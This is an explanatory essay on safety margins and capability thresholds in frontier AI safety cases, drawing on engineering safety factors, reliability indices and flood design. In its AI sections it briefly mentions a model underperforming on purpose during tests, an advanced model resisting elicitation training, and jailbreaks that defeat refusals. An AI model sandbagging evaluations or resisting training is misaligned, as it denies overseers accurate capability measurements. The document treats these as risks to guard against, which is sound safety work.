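# Safety margins and capability thresholds in AI safety cases

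## Safety cases, capability thresholds and margins

A safety margin is the distance between the state of a system and the point at which it becomes unsafe. Engineers have long built such margins into bridges, dams and aircraft because they don't know exactly how much load a structure will bear or how strong its materials are. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, face a related problem. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, to help decide whether to release it. A margin leaves room for abilities the tests may have missed and for those the model may gain later.

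### What a safety case contains

Safety margins are part of a larger argument called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The practice began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

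A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a chatbot open to the general public does not pose an unacceptable risk. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the chatbot cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Evidence consists of observable facts, such as test scores, reports from outside testers and the results of expert consultations. The developer uses arguments to connect the evidence to the claims, explaining why a low score on a particular test is a reason to believe the smaller claim, and why the smaller claims together are enough to support the large one.

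A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, the model may have underperformed on purpose, or the test may have covered textbook knowledge when the real obstacle is laboratory skill. A developer can answer a defeater with more evidence or a narrower claim. It can also leave a margin wide enough that the claim would still hold if the defeater were partly true, which is the main reason safety cases include margins.

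Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed the method's name but left out much of its substance. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the case. AI safety cases mostly rely on a failure to find problems in a finished model. If the criticism is right (and it fits much of the early work), a margin in an AI safety case has to do more than a margin in an engine, because it must partly make up for design knowledge that the developer does not have.

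### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and explains them using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, just as an infant who cannot walk will not steal the diamond.
- **Control:** the model might manage it if left free, but restrictions prevent it, as when the robber is in jail.
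- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause harm and reliably does not, like a capable robber with a firm commitment to the law.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser vouches for the model's safety, as the manager of a security firm might vouch for the diamond's.

Margins apply most obviously to inability arguments. In the standard version, a red team (testers who play the attacker) lists the ways users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. If a model cannot do the proxy tasks even after training aimed at them, it presumably cannot do the dangerous thing either. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since developed this argument into a template for safety cases about cyberattacks.

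Control arguments depend on safeguards, which are measures that prevent harm from a capable model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, gives examples that include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. Filters and access limits restrict a model from outside, whereas refusal training changes how the model behaves, so an argument that relies on refusals is partly about trustworthiness. In practice developers combine these measures, and "safeguards argument" is a convenient name for an argument based on the combination.

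### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

An inability argument needs a definition of "too capable", which a capability threshold provides. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must have stronger protections in place. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google sets each one by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them.

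A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of the harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

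The figures researchers have offered for AI are illustrative. Buhl and colleagues give an example limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% for a catastrophe over a whole deployment. The periods and harms differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a gap of four orders of magnitude suggests how unsettled the question is.

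Ability and risk can come apart. As Koessler and colleagues note, risk also depends on how many malicious people have access to a model, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Their recommendation is to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then to model the paths from ability to harm, and then to work out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Developers would rely on it for most decisions, because estimates of risk are still much less reliable than measurements of ability. (Regulators use a third measure, the amount of computation that went into training, but Koessler and colleagues regard this as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.)

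Developers have tended to skip the first of these steps. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but finds no explicit link between that definition and OpenAI's capability thresholds.

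AIGI (2025), a governance research group at Oxford, describes an alternative in which tiers are based on the harm a system can be expected to cause, and each tier has its own required protections. The European code is closer to company practice. Its signatories must define tiers by capability and may add estimates of risk. Anthropic moved partly towards a risk-based approach in February 2026, when it rewrote its scaling policy to include reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models.

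Any flaw in a capability threshold also affects the margin measured from it. Proof that a model is far below the threshold is about the model's ability, and it bears on the chance of harm only if the developer has also justified the threshold. Buhl and colleagues therefore want that justification included in the safety case.

### The basic condition

Suppose a developer measures a dangerous ability on some scale and obtains the result C, while the capability threshold on the same scale is T. It is not enough for C to be smaller than T. The developer needs

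C + e + g + d < T

where e is an allowance for test error, g for the elicitation gap, and d for later growth. In words: measured capability, plus allowances for what the test got wrong, for what it failed to draw out and for what the model may gain afterwards, must stay below the threshold.

Test error includes chance, since a test has a limited number of tasks and a model's score may vary between runs. It also includes the mismatch between a proxy task and the ability it represents. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, accuracy above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development is a proxy for the ability to give a terrorist detailed instructions. The questions could easily be harder or easier than giving those instructions.

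Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, by prompting, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability the test shows and the ability someone could draw out. Clymer and colleagues considered supervised fine-tuning the best method available in 2024. Testers train the model on human demonstrations of the task and see whether it can then do it. Failure after such training is strong evidence of inability, but it can mislead. The demonstrations may be too few, or the model may be able to do the task in a way that none of them shows. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Google also cautions that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. The allowance g therefore has to cover what a determined outsider could achieve, and the tester's own best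 attempt is only a lower bound on that.

Growth covers changes after the test, which can come from further training, better prompts or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the computation spent on the original training run. Once a model's improvements exceed these allowances, the case lapses and the developer must prepare a new one.

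The European code states a similar condition in words. Signatories must judge whether risks are acceptable "incorporating a safety margin", and the margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. These correspond fairly well to d, g and e. The code also lists the possibility that someone will circumvent or disable the safeguards, which is not relevant to an inability argument and belongs in a different calculation. The European Commission does not give a number for the margin. It must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and signatories must report its details and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

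### Threshold, warning line, buffer and margin

An invented example may help to separate these four terms. Suppose the capability threshold is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model scores 35. The developer allows 5 points for test error, 10 for the elicitation gap and 8 for growth before the next test. Adding these to the score gives 58, which is below the threshold, so the condition holds.

The safety margin is the distance from the measured score to the threshold, here 25 points. The allowances take up 23 of those points. The buffer is the part of the margin that the developer fixes in advance to absorb growth or delay between tests, here 8 points. The warning line is the test score at which the developer must act. It is 37, because a model with that score would reach the threshold if every allowance were needed in full. A successor that scored 40 would be past the warning line, though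 still 20 points short of the threshold.

The size of the buffer depends on how often the developer tests. If growth is steady and the developer doubles the interval between tests, the allowance for growth rises from 8 points to 16, the total comes to 66, and the original model no longer passes. The developer would then have to return to more frequent testing or reduce the other allowances. Chance can push a score in either direction, but the elicitation gap and growth both put the true ability above the measured one, so the errors do not cancel out as measurement errors often do.

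Developers began to write buffers into their policies in 2023, and Google now uses similar terms. It sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up so much that the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, Google's response may include updating the threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was set in the wrong place. But companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and Koessler and colleagues argue that guarding against this is a main benefit of setting risk thresholds in advance. Letting a company change an alert threshold after a model has reached it gives up some of that protection.

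The arithmetic above also assumes a scale on which points can be added and subtracted, and such scales are hard to find. Clymer and colleagues describe a margin as a difference in difficulty. Testers try a model on easier versions of a dangerous task. If it can manage only an easy version, the margin is the difference between that version and the dangerous task itself, such as carrying out a cyberattack in the wild without human help. This ranks the tasks by difficulty but does not measure how many months of progress lie between them, or how much of the gap better elicitation would close. Where a developer has only such a ranking, the condition is better read as a list of what the safety case must argue for than as a sum.

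### Load and resistance

Structural engineers describe the same problem with two quantities. The load is what a structure must bear, such as the weight of traffic or the force of the wind. The resistance is the most it can bear before it fails. The structure is safe as long as its resistance exceeds the load, and the margin is the difference between them.

In an inability argument, the model's capability corresponds to the load, and the capability threshold corresponds to the resistance. The left side of the basic condition, measured capability with its three allowances, is therefore a cautious estimate of the load.

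In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model has the dangerous ability, so the load becomes the requests and attempts at misuse that reach the model, and the resistance becomes the safeguards. This load can grow even if the model stays the same, because more people use it or because someone discovers a better jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals.

The mapping is an analogy that helps organise the subject, but it is imperfect on both sides. The strength of a steel beam is a physical fact that engineers can test by breaking beams, whereas a capability threshold is a decision about where danger begins, and its author can revise it in a new version of a document. Safeguards are more like the beam because testers can try to break them. But people who want to misuse a model look for the weakest safeguard, unlike traffic crossing a bridge, which does not look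 for the weakest part. Clymer and colleagues account for this in control arguments by assuming that some users and models will pursue the best strategy they have for causing a catastrophe.

The distinction also determines what a developer must show when a model becomes more capable. Google treats a model as acceptable if it has reached none of the capability levels in the framework. Once a model reaches a critical level, the developer can no longer argue that it is far from the threshold, and Google requires a safety case to inform its assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. (Google uses the term "safety case" only in this situation, whereas Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues also apply it to inability arguments.) In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected frontier models in general to reach this point eventually if capabilities kept accelerating, and warned that the methods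 for supporting the other kinds of argument were much less developed than those for inability.

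## How engineers came to size margins

Builders have made their structures stronger than necessary since at least antiquity. They judged the extra strength by experience, and explicit numbers came much later. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) traces the earliest recorded use of the term "safety factor" to W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Over the next century, engineers moved from such rules of thumb towards probabilities but never gave up the rules entirely.

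### The factor of safety

A factor of safety is the load at which a structure would fail, divided by the greatest load engineers expect it to carry. A bridge that would fail under 200 tonnes and should never carry more than 100 has a factor of 2.

In permissible stress design, engineers divide the stress at which a material fails by the safety factor. Stress is force per unit of area. If a steel fails at 300 megapascals and the factor is 2, the permissible stress is 150 megapascals, and the engineer makes every part thick enough to keep the calculated stress below that. This single factor has to allow for everything the engineer is unsure of, from the weight of the traffic to the quality of the steel.

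A safety factor is a multiplier, whereas a margin is an added amount, such as the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. The aircraft industry has its own "margin of safety", which Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads* defines as the factor minus one, usually expressed as a percentage. By that definition, a factor of 1.5 is a margin of 50%.

Engineers choose larger safety factors when they know less. A rule of thumb in Machine Design's *What's the Difference Between Failure Theories?* gives 1.25 to 2 for ductile materials, which stretch before they break, if the load is steady and the engineer has high confidence in the data. The factor rises to 4 or more if the loads are uncertain. Brittle materials break with less warning, so their range starts at 3 even when the data are good.

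Similar rules exist outside engineering. In 1954 two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive at one-hundredth of a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. As Hansson notes in *Safety Factors*, people now often explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans. Much of this reasoning seems to have come after the number was chosen.

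Such numbers still have value. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat them as ways to reach a decision, not as tests of whether the decision is right. The numbers appeal to people because they are simple and because those who use them often can't or won't wait for better data before making a judgment. But engineers are slow to learn from experience that a factor is too large. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that they rarely learn how much reserve strength their structures have, because most structures never collapse. A century without a collapse suggests that the factor was large enough, but it doesn't show whether a factor half that size would also have been enough.

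### Limit load and ultimate load

Aircraft designers have a strong reason to keep the factor small, because extra strength means extra weight. The factor they use is 1.5.

The limit load is the greatest load that designers expect an aircraft to meet in service, for example in a severe gust. The structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. The ultimate load is 1.5 times the limit load. According to the aviation safety reference SKYbrary (*Ultimate Load*), the structure must support this load for at least three seconds without failing, with certain exceptions.

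Suppose the limit load on a wing is 100 tonnes. In a static test, engineers load the wing to 150 tonnes, and it passes if it stays intact at that load for three seconds, even if it bends permanently. The three-second requirement does not apply to dynamic tests that simulate the actual loading. The US rule, *Factor of safety* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise.

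*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, describes how the 1.5 factor of safety evolved. Nobody derived it from a theory. In the early 1920s the factor was nominally 2. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. One reason was that aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were already flying safely.

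Zipay and colleagues reject the popular explanation that 1.5 is the ratio between the stress at which an aluminium alloy breaks and the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. The Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tail loads when it began to use that alloy, and the ratio for other aircraft materials of the period ranged from about 1.25 to 1.85.

The 1.5 safety factor is meant to cover only accidental loads above the limit, bending under those loads that could endanger the structure, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. Engineers account for variation in the metal's strength separately, by testing samples and using a statistically cautious strength value before applying the factor.

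Loads do exceed the limit, though rarely. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence considerably beyond its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and survived forces of up to 5g.

Zipay and colleagues suggest a simple way to estimate how much protection a factor of 1.5 provides. They assume that loads follow a normal distribution around zero, as if gusts pushed up as often as down, and that every airframe fails at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations from zero, a factor of 1.5 puts the ultimate load at 4.5, and about 3 loads in a million exceed it. A factor of 1.4 raises this to about 13 in a million, and a factor of 1.25 to about 88. But if the limit load is only two standard deviations from zero, about 1,350 loads in a million exceed the ultimate load even with a factor of 1.5. This failure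 probability is roughly 400 times higher than with the same factor and a limit load at three standard deviations, so the choice of limit load can matter more than the choice of factor.

### The reliability index

That estimate treats strength as one exact number, but two beams from the same factory will fail at slightly different loads. The reliability index accounts for variation in both strength and load. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, *The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024), credit it to a 1969 paper by the engineer C. A. Cornell.

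Let R be the resistance of a structure and L the load on it. Assume that both follow normal distributions and that they are independent, so that a high load is no more likely to fall on a weak structure than on a strong one. The margin is

g = R − L

and the structure fails if g is below zero. The average margin is the mean of R minus the mean of L. Its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, is the variance of R *plus* the variance of L. The variances add even though the margin is a difference, because a surprise on either side makes the margin less predictable.

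The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. The only thing left to find is how many standard deviations separate the average margin from zero. This is the reliability index, written β (beta):

β = (mean R − mean L) / √(variance R + variance L)

The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

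Take two structures, each with a mean load of 100 and a mean resistance of 150.

| | Steady case | Variable case |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of safety (150/100) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of load | 10 | 25 |
| Standard deviation of resistance | 10 | 15 |
| Standard deviation of margin | √200 ≈ 14.1 | √850 ≈ 29.2 |
| β | 50/14.1 ≈ 3.5 | 50/29.2 ≈ 1.7 |
| Failure probability | about 0.0002 | about 0.04 |

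Both structures have a factor of safety of 1.5 and an average margin of 50, but the first has a failure probability of about 1 in 5,000 and the second about 1 in 23, a difference that can't be seen from the factor of safety alone.

Engineers can also use the formula to find where better control would help most. In the variable case, the load contributes 625 of the 850 units of variance. Halving the load's standard deviation would cut the failure probability from about 4% to about 0.5%, while halving the resistance's standard deviation would cut it only to about 3%. Neither change would affect the factor of safety.

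Engineers can also calculate the factor from a reliability target, instead of starting with a factor as Wöhler did with his 2. In a worked example from Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*, a part has a mean strength of 200 megapascals with a standard deviation of 20, and the stress on it has a standard deviation of 25. A reliability target of 0.999 requires a β of 3.09, so the mean stress can be no more than about 101 megapascals. The part therefore needs a factor of almost 2.

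With normal distributions, a β of 5 corresponds to a failure probability of about 3 in 10 million. The University of British Columbia slides mark it as wrong to read a β of 5 as a probability of 10 to the power of minus 5.

A more serious problem is that load and resistance may not be normally distributed. Engineers can still calculate the probability of failure by multiplying the likelihood of each possible load by the probability that the resistance is lower, then adding up the results. The JCSS's *Reliability Analysis Principles* defines β as the number that corresponds to this probability on the standard normal distribution, so engineers can use the same index with other distributions.

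But engineers still need to know the distributions, and often they do not. *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a paper on steel structures, therefore uses only means and standard deviations. In its logarithmic version of the index, β is the logarithm of mean resistance over mean load, divided by the combined relative variation of the two. This gives a β of about 3.4 for the steady case and about 1.5 for the variable case, not far from the earlier results.

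The two formulas give very different results when failure is very unlikely. Suppose the mean resistance in the steady case rises to 200 and the standard deviations stay at 10. The first formula gives a failure probability of about 8 in 10 trillion, and the logarithmic one gives about 3 in 10 billion, which is several hundred times higher. Both are consistent with the same averages and spread. Hansson explains that tests of a material often cannot distinguish between two plausible distributions that hardly differ in the middle but may differ greatly in the tails, where failures occur. A very small failure probability may therefore depend more on the assumed curve than on the structure. Flood engineers have the same problem with rare floods.

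### Partial factors

Few engineers carry out a full probability calculation for an ordinary building. Design codes instead provide partial factors, which are separate factors for different sources of uncertainty. Code writers do the probabilistic work in advance, so the engineer only has to apply the factors.

Engineers derive the factors from the reliability index. Suppose a code requires a β of 3.5. In the variable case, the standard deviation of the margin is 29.2, so the mean resistance must exceed the mean load of 100 by 3.5 × 29.2, or about 102. The structure therefore needs a mean resistance of about 202 instead of 150.

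The engineer can divide this margin of 102 between load and resistance in proportion to their variances, 625 and 225, which gives 75 points to the load and 27 to the resistance. The engineer then designs for a load of 175, which is 1.75 times its mean, and counts on a resistance of 175, which is about 0.87 times its mean. These two multipliers are the partial factors. In the steady case, where the variances are equal, the same target produces a load factor of only about 1.25 and a resistance factor of about 0.83.

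Codes also separate one kind of load from another. Missouri S&T gives the standard American form, which engineers call load and resistance factor design:

γ_D P_D + γ_L P_L < φ P_U

P_D is the dead load, the weight of the structure itself. P_L is the live load, the weight the structure is there to hold, such as people and furniture. P_U is the load at which the structure stops being useful. The two gammas are load factors, normally above 1, and φ is a resistance factor below 1.

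With illustrative factors of 1.2 for dead load, 1.6 for live load and 0.9 for resistance, a heavy structure with a dead load of 90 and a live load of 10 needs a resistance of about 138. A light structure with the same total load, but a dead load of 20 and a live load of 80, needs about 169. The light structure needs more strength because live loads such as crowds are harder to predict than the weight of concrete. A single factor of safety would give both structures the same required strength.

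Much of the American work on these factors comes from *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 report by Ellingwood, Galambos, Cornell and a fourth colleague. A single set of factors cannot give every beam and column exactly the same reliability, so in a 1982 follow-up paper, *Probability Based Load Criteria*, Ellingwood, MacGregor and colleagues chose the form of the inequality and then used constrained optimization to find the best load factors within set limits.

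Somebody still has to choose the target. NIST, the US standards institute, writes in its history of the 1980 report that the people who write building codes have to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" on behalf of society. Frangopol, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain that engineers set a lower target for an existing bridge than for a new one, and that the target depends on the consequences of failure, the remaining service life and the relative cost of improving safety. Strengthening a finished bridge usually costs far more than specifying a thicker beam in the design of a new one.

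NAFEMS says in *Concepts in load application and stressing* that partial factors represent uncertainty "albeit crudely". They are still better than a single factor because they give larger allowances to the quantities that are more uncertain.

### Margins for systems that nobody can test whole

Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, but some systems are impossible or impractical to test fully. Engineers may be tempted to use a larger safety factor instead. Zipay and colleagues found that some spacecraft engineers were using a factor of 2 to justify not testing structures at all.

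Zipay and colleagues trace the practice of replacing tests with a higher safety factor partly to a narrow agreement early in the Space Shuttle programme. Some Air Force payloads had already passed tests at ultimate load and then needed modifications to fly on the Shuttle. Engineers agreed that they could certify the modifications by analysis alone if they used a safety factor of 2. Engineers later applied the same factor to structures that had never been tested at ultimate load. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high factor cannot make up for a wrong understanding of how the load travels through a structure.

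Nuclear weapons are an extreme case because the United States no longer conducts full nuclear tests. In 2001 the US nuclear security agency and its three weapons laboratories began developing a method called Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU), as Helton describes in *Quantification of margins and uncertainties*. It combines computer models with tests of parts and subsystems.

*Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) describes three elements of the method: a performance threshold, a margin beyond it, and a quantified uncertainty in both. Its example is an electrical system that must deliver a minimum voltage. The margin is the delivered voltage minus the minimum. It must be positive, and large enough to allow for variation in the delivered voltage from one unit to the next and for possible uncertainty in the minimum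 itself.

Suppose the minimum is 28 volts and the system delivers 32, so the margin M is 4 volts. If the uncertainty U is 2 volts, the ratio M/U is 2. If U is 5 volts, the ratio is 0.8, and the true margin could easily be negative. The ratio resembles the reliability index β, and would equal it if the margin followed a normal distribution with standard deviation U.

In QMU, however, U usually combines variability, such as differences between units from the same production line, with lack of knowledge, for example about whether a computer model describes the physics correctly. Two systems might both have a ratio of 2, with U based on measurements of hundreds of units for the first and on a few experts' guesses about the model's error for the second. More tests could greatly reduce the second system's uncertainty but would hardly change the first's.

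For this reason, Pilch and colleagues do not want anyone to base a decision on the ratios alone. The assumptions behind U are hard to see once it has become a single number. They recommend that engineers report variability and lack of knowledge separately, and that decision makers weigh the results alongside engineering judgment and practical limits such as time and money.

Pilch and Trucano do think QMU is better than the earlier approach at Sandia National Laboratories, where they worked. That approach relied on cautious requirements, scenarios and assessments, and it led people to assert that a margin existed without measuring its size precisely. Someone who combines cautious assumptions may well end up with a safe system, but will not know how large the margin is or which assumption contributes most to it.

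### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

The worked example above gave two very different structures the same factor of safety, which is a good argument for abandoning the factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues more generally that the probability of failure should replace it, because that probability is the only rational measure of safety. If load and resistance both vary, the ratio between them varies too, and a single value of the factor marks only the middle of that ratio's distribution.

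Hansson replies that structures also fail for reasons other than variation in loads and materials. On the standard account, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with probability distributions. The other three concern mistakes or gaps in the engineers' own understanding, and it is hard to see how a calculation could accurately allow for the possibility that it is wrong.

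Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who has a convincing design for an unsinkable boat. An analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save. Hansson argues that a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and going without them would then be disastrous.

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011), Doorn and Hansson conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure achieves. In most applications, though, there is too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain essential for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

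Zipay and colleagues would dispute part of this. They argue that the 1.5 factor does not cover faulty analysis, poor design or manufacturing errors, and that an aircraft with misdrilled holes is lucky if the extra strength saves it. They differ partly because Hansson describes what a reserve of strength can protect against, whereas Zipay and colleagues worry about engineers who count on it. An engineer who accepts a known defect because "the factor will cover it" has used up strength that the aircraft may need in a storm.

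Extra strength helps against a mistake that acts like a somewhat higher load or a somewhat weaker part, but it does much less against an event of a different kind. In 1991, for example, a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, deployed in flight on a Boeing 767 over Thailand. The aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board. Thorburn and MacArthur make a related criticism of the European building codes. They argue that adjusting partial factors mostly affects cost and serviceability, and that the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction.

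So safety factors cover unknown failures and human error only partly. That is still a reason to keep them, because a probability calculation makes no allowance for a failure it leaves out, while spare strength may absorb some of the damage. Vrouwenvelder (2014) observes in *Reliability based structural design* that reliability analysis should in principle be able to handle every kind of uncertainty, but that in practice engineers also rely on other concepts, including robustness and quality assurance.

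The probabilities in design codes are more useful for comparing designs under one code than for predicting how many buildings will fall down. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* reports that two equally well-justified codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

A factor alone doesn't show how much safety it provides, but comparing factors still lets a designer weigh the added risk of failure against the weight saved. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the ultimate factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of an aircraft's structural weight, and that lowering it to 1.25 saves about 10.5%. On the simple estimate described earlier, with the limit load at three standard deviations, the first change makes failure about four times as likely and the second about 26 times as likely.

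NASA accepted a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft, mainly to save weight. The figure came from a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane. Engineers in that study paired it with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation, but NASA programmes later used 1.4 without the second factor. To make up for the lower factor, engineers updated the flight software on the day of launch to control the loads during ascent, restricted manoeuvres on re-entry, and fitted instruments to check their models against flight data.

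## Random loads from nature and random inputs to software

NASA could make up for a smaller safety factor by limiting the loads on its spacecraft, but dam engineers cannot limit the rain. They have to estimate the floods a dam may face, often from a few decades of records, and then provide enough storage and spillway capacity to handle them. Software engineers use some of the same mathematics to estimate how often a program will fail, but program inputs differ from floodwater in ways that change the protection a margin can provide.

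### How a reservoir absorbs a flood

The water in a reservoir follows a simple balance. Over any period,

change in storage = inflow − outflow

Inflow comes from rivers and rain. Outflow is mostly water that operators release through turbines and through spillways, the channels that carry surplus water past the dam. The lake rises when more water comes in than goes out.

A reservoir might have room for another 100 million cubic metres and a spillway that can release 2,000 cubic metres per second. If a flood brings in 3,000 per second, the reservoir gains 1,000 per second and fills in about 28 hours. If the flood ends sooner, the reservoir doesn't overflow, even though the inflow was 50% greater than the spillway could release. A flood of 6,000 per second would fill the same space in about 7 hours. Storage therefore protects against short peaks much better than against long floods, and it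 gives operators time to open gates or warn people downstream.

Dams also have freeboard, which the US Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1110-2-13* defines as the vertical distance between the design water level and the top of the dam. It leaves room for waves and for errors in the flood estimate. The top of Oroville Dam in California is at 922 feet, and the dam's 1970 flood-control report gives spillway capacities for a lake level of 917 feet, 5 feet lower.

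### Return periods and yearly maxima

Engineers describe the size of a flood by how rarely it occurs. The 100-year flood is the flow that a river has a 1% chance of equalling or exceeding in any one year. The US government chose this level in the 1960s for its flood insurance programme, as a compromise between protecting the public and regulating too strictly.

Terms like "100-year flood" wrongly suggest that such floods come at regular intervals. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between 10-year floods ranged from 4 to 28 years over a 98-year period.

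If every year has the same chance and the years are independent, the probability of at least one T-year flood in n years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

A dam with a 50-year life has a 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, chance of facing at least one 100-year flood. VC Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007) gives the same answer for a flood control project. The chance is 26% over a 30-year mortgage and 63% over a century. An engineer who wants no more than a 1% chance in 50 years has to design for roughly the 5,000-year flood.

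To find the size of such a flood, engineers take the highest flow from each year on record and fit a probability distribution to these yearly maxima. Extreme value theory helps them choose the distribution. The sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, and in a similar way the maximum of many independent quantities, suitably scaled, tends towards a single family of curves if it settles on any curve at all. This family is the generalised extreme value distribution:

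F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

F(x) is the probability that the year's highest flow is no more than x. The location μ sets where typical yearly maxima lie, the scale σ sets how much they vary, and the shape ξ (xi) sets how fast the probability of very large floods falls away. If ξ is negative, the curve has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero or positive there is no limit, and a positive ξ makes huge floods much more likely. (At zero the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)).)

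The shape of the curve matters a lot for rare floods. Here are three curves for an invented river with μ = 1,000 and σ = 300 cubic metres per second.

| Shape ξ | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 10,000-year flood | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,610 | 2,110 | 2,810 | 4,000 |
| 0 | 1,680 | 2,380 | 3,760 | none |
| 0.1 | 1,760 | 2,750 | 5,540 | none |

The curves' 10-year floods differ by about 10%, so a few decades of records may not show which curve is right. But the 10,000-year flood on the last curve is twice the one on the first. Structural engineers have the same problem when they calculate very small failure probabilities, which depend on the tails of distributions.

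American practice mostly uses another curve, the log-Pearson Type III distribution. Federal guidelines first recommended fitting it to annual peak flows in 1967, according to USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (2018). Using this curve also requires extrapolation, and even the 100-year flood can be quite uncertain. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the 90% range for the 100-year flood is 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. The upper flow is about 54% greater than the lower one, but the river would be only 2.25 feet higher. A few feet of extra height can therefore cover a large error in the flow estimate, at least on a river with a similarly shaped channel.

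### The probable maximum flood

If a dam's failure would kill many people, engineers may design it for the "probable maximum flood" rather than for a flood with a chosen return period. The Army Corps of Engineers defines the probable maximum flood as the most severe flood "considered reasonably possible" at a site, given its weather and hydrology.

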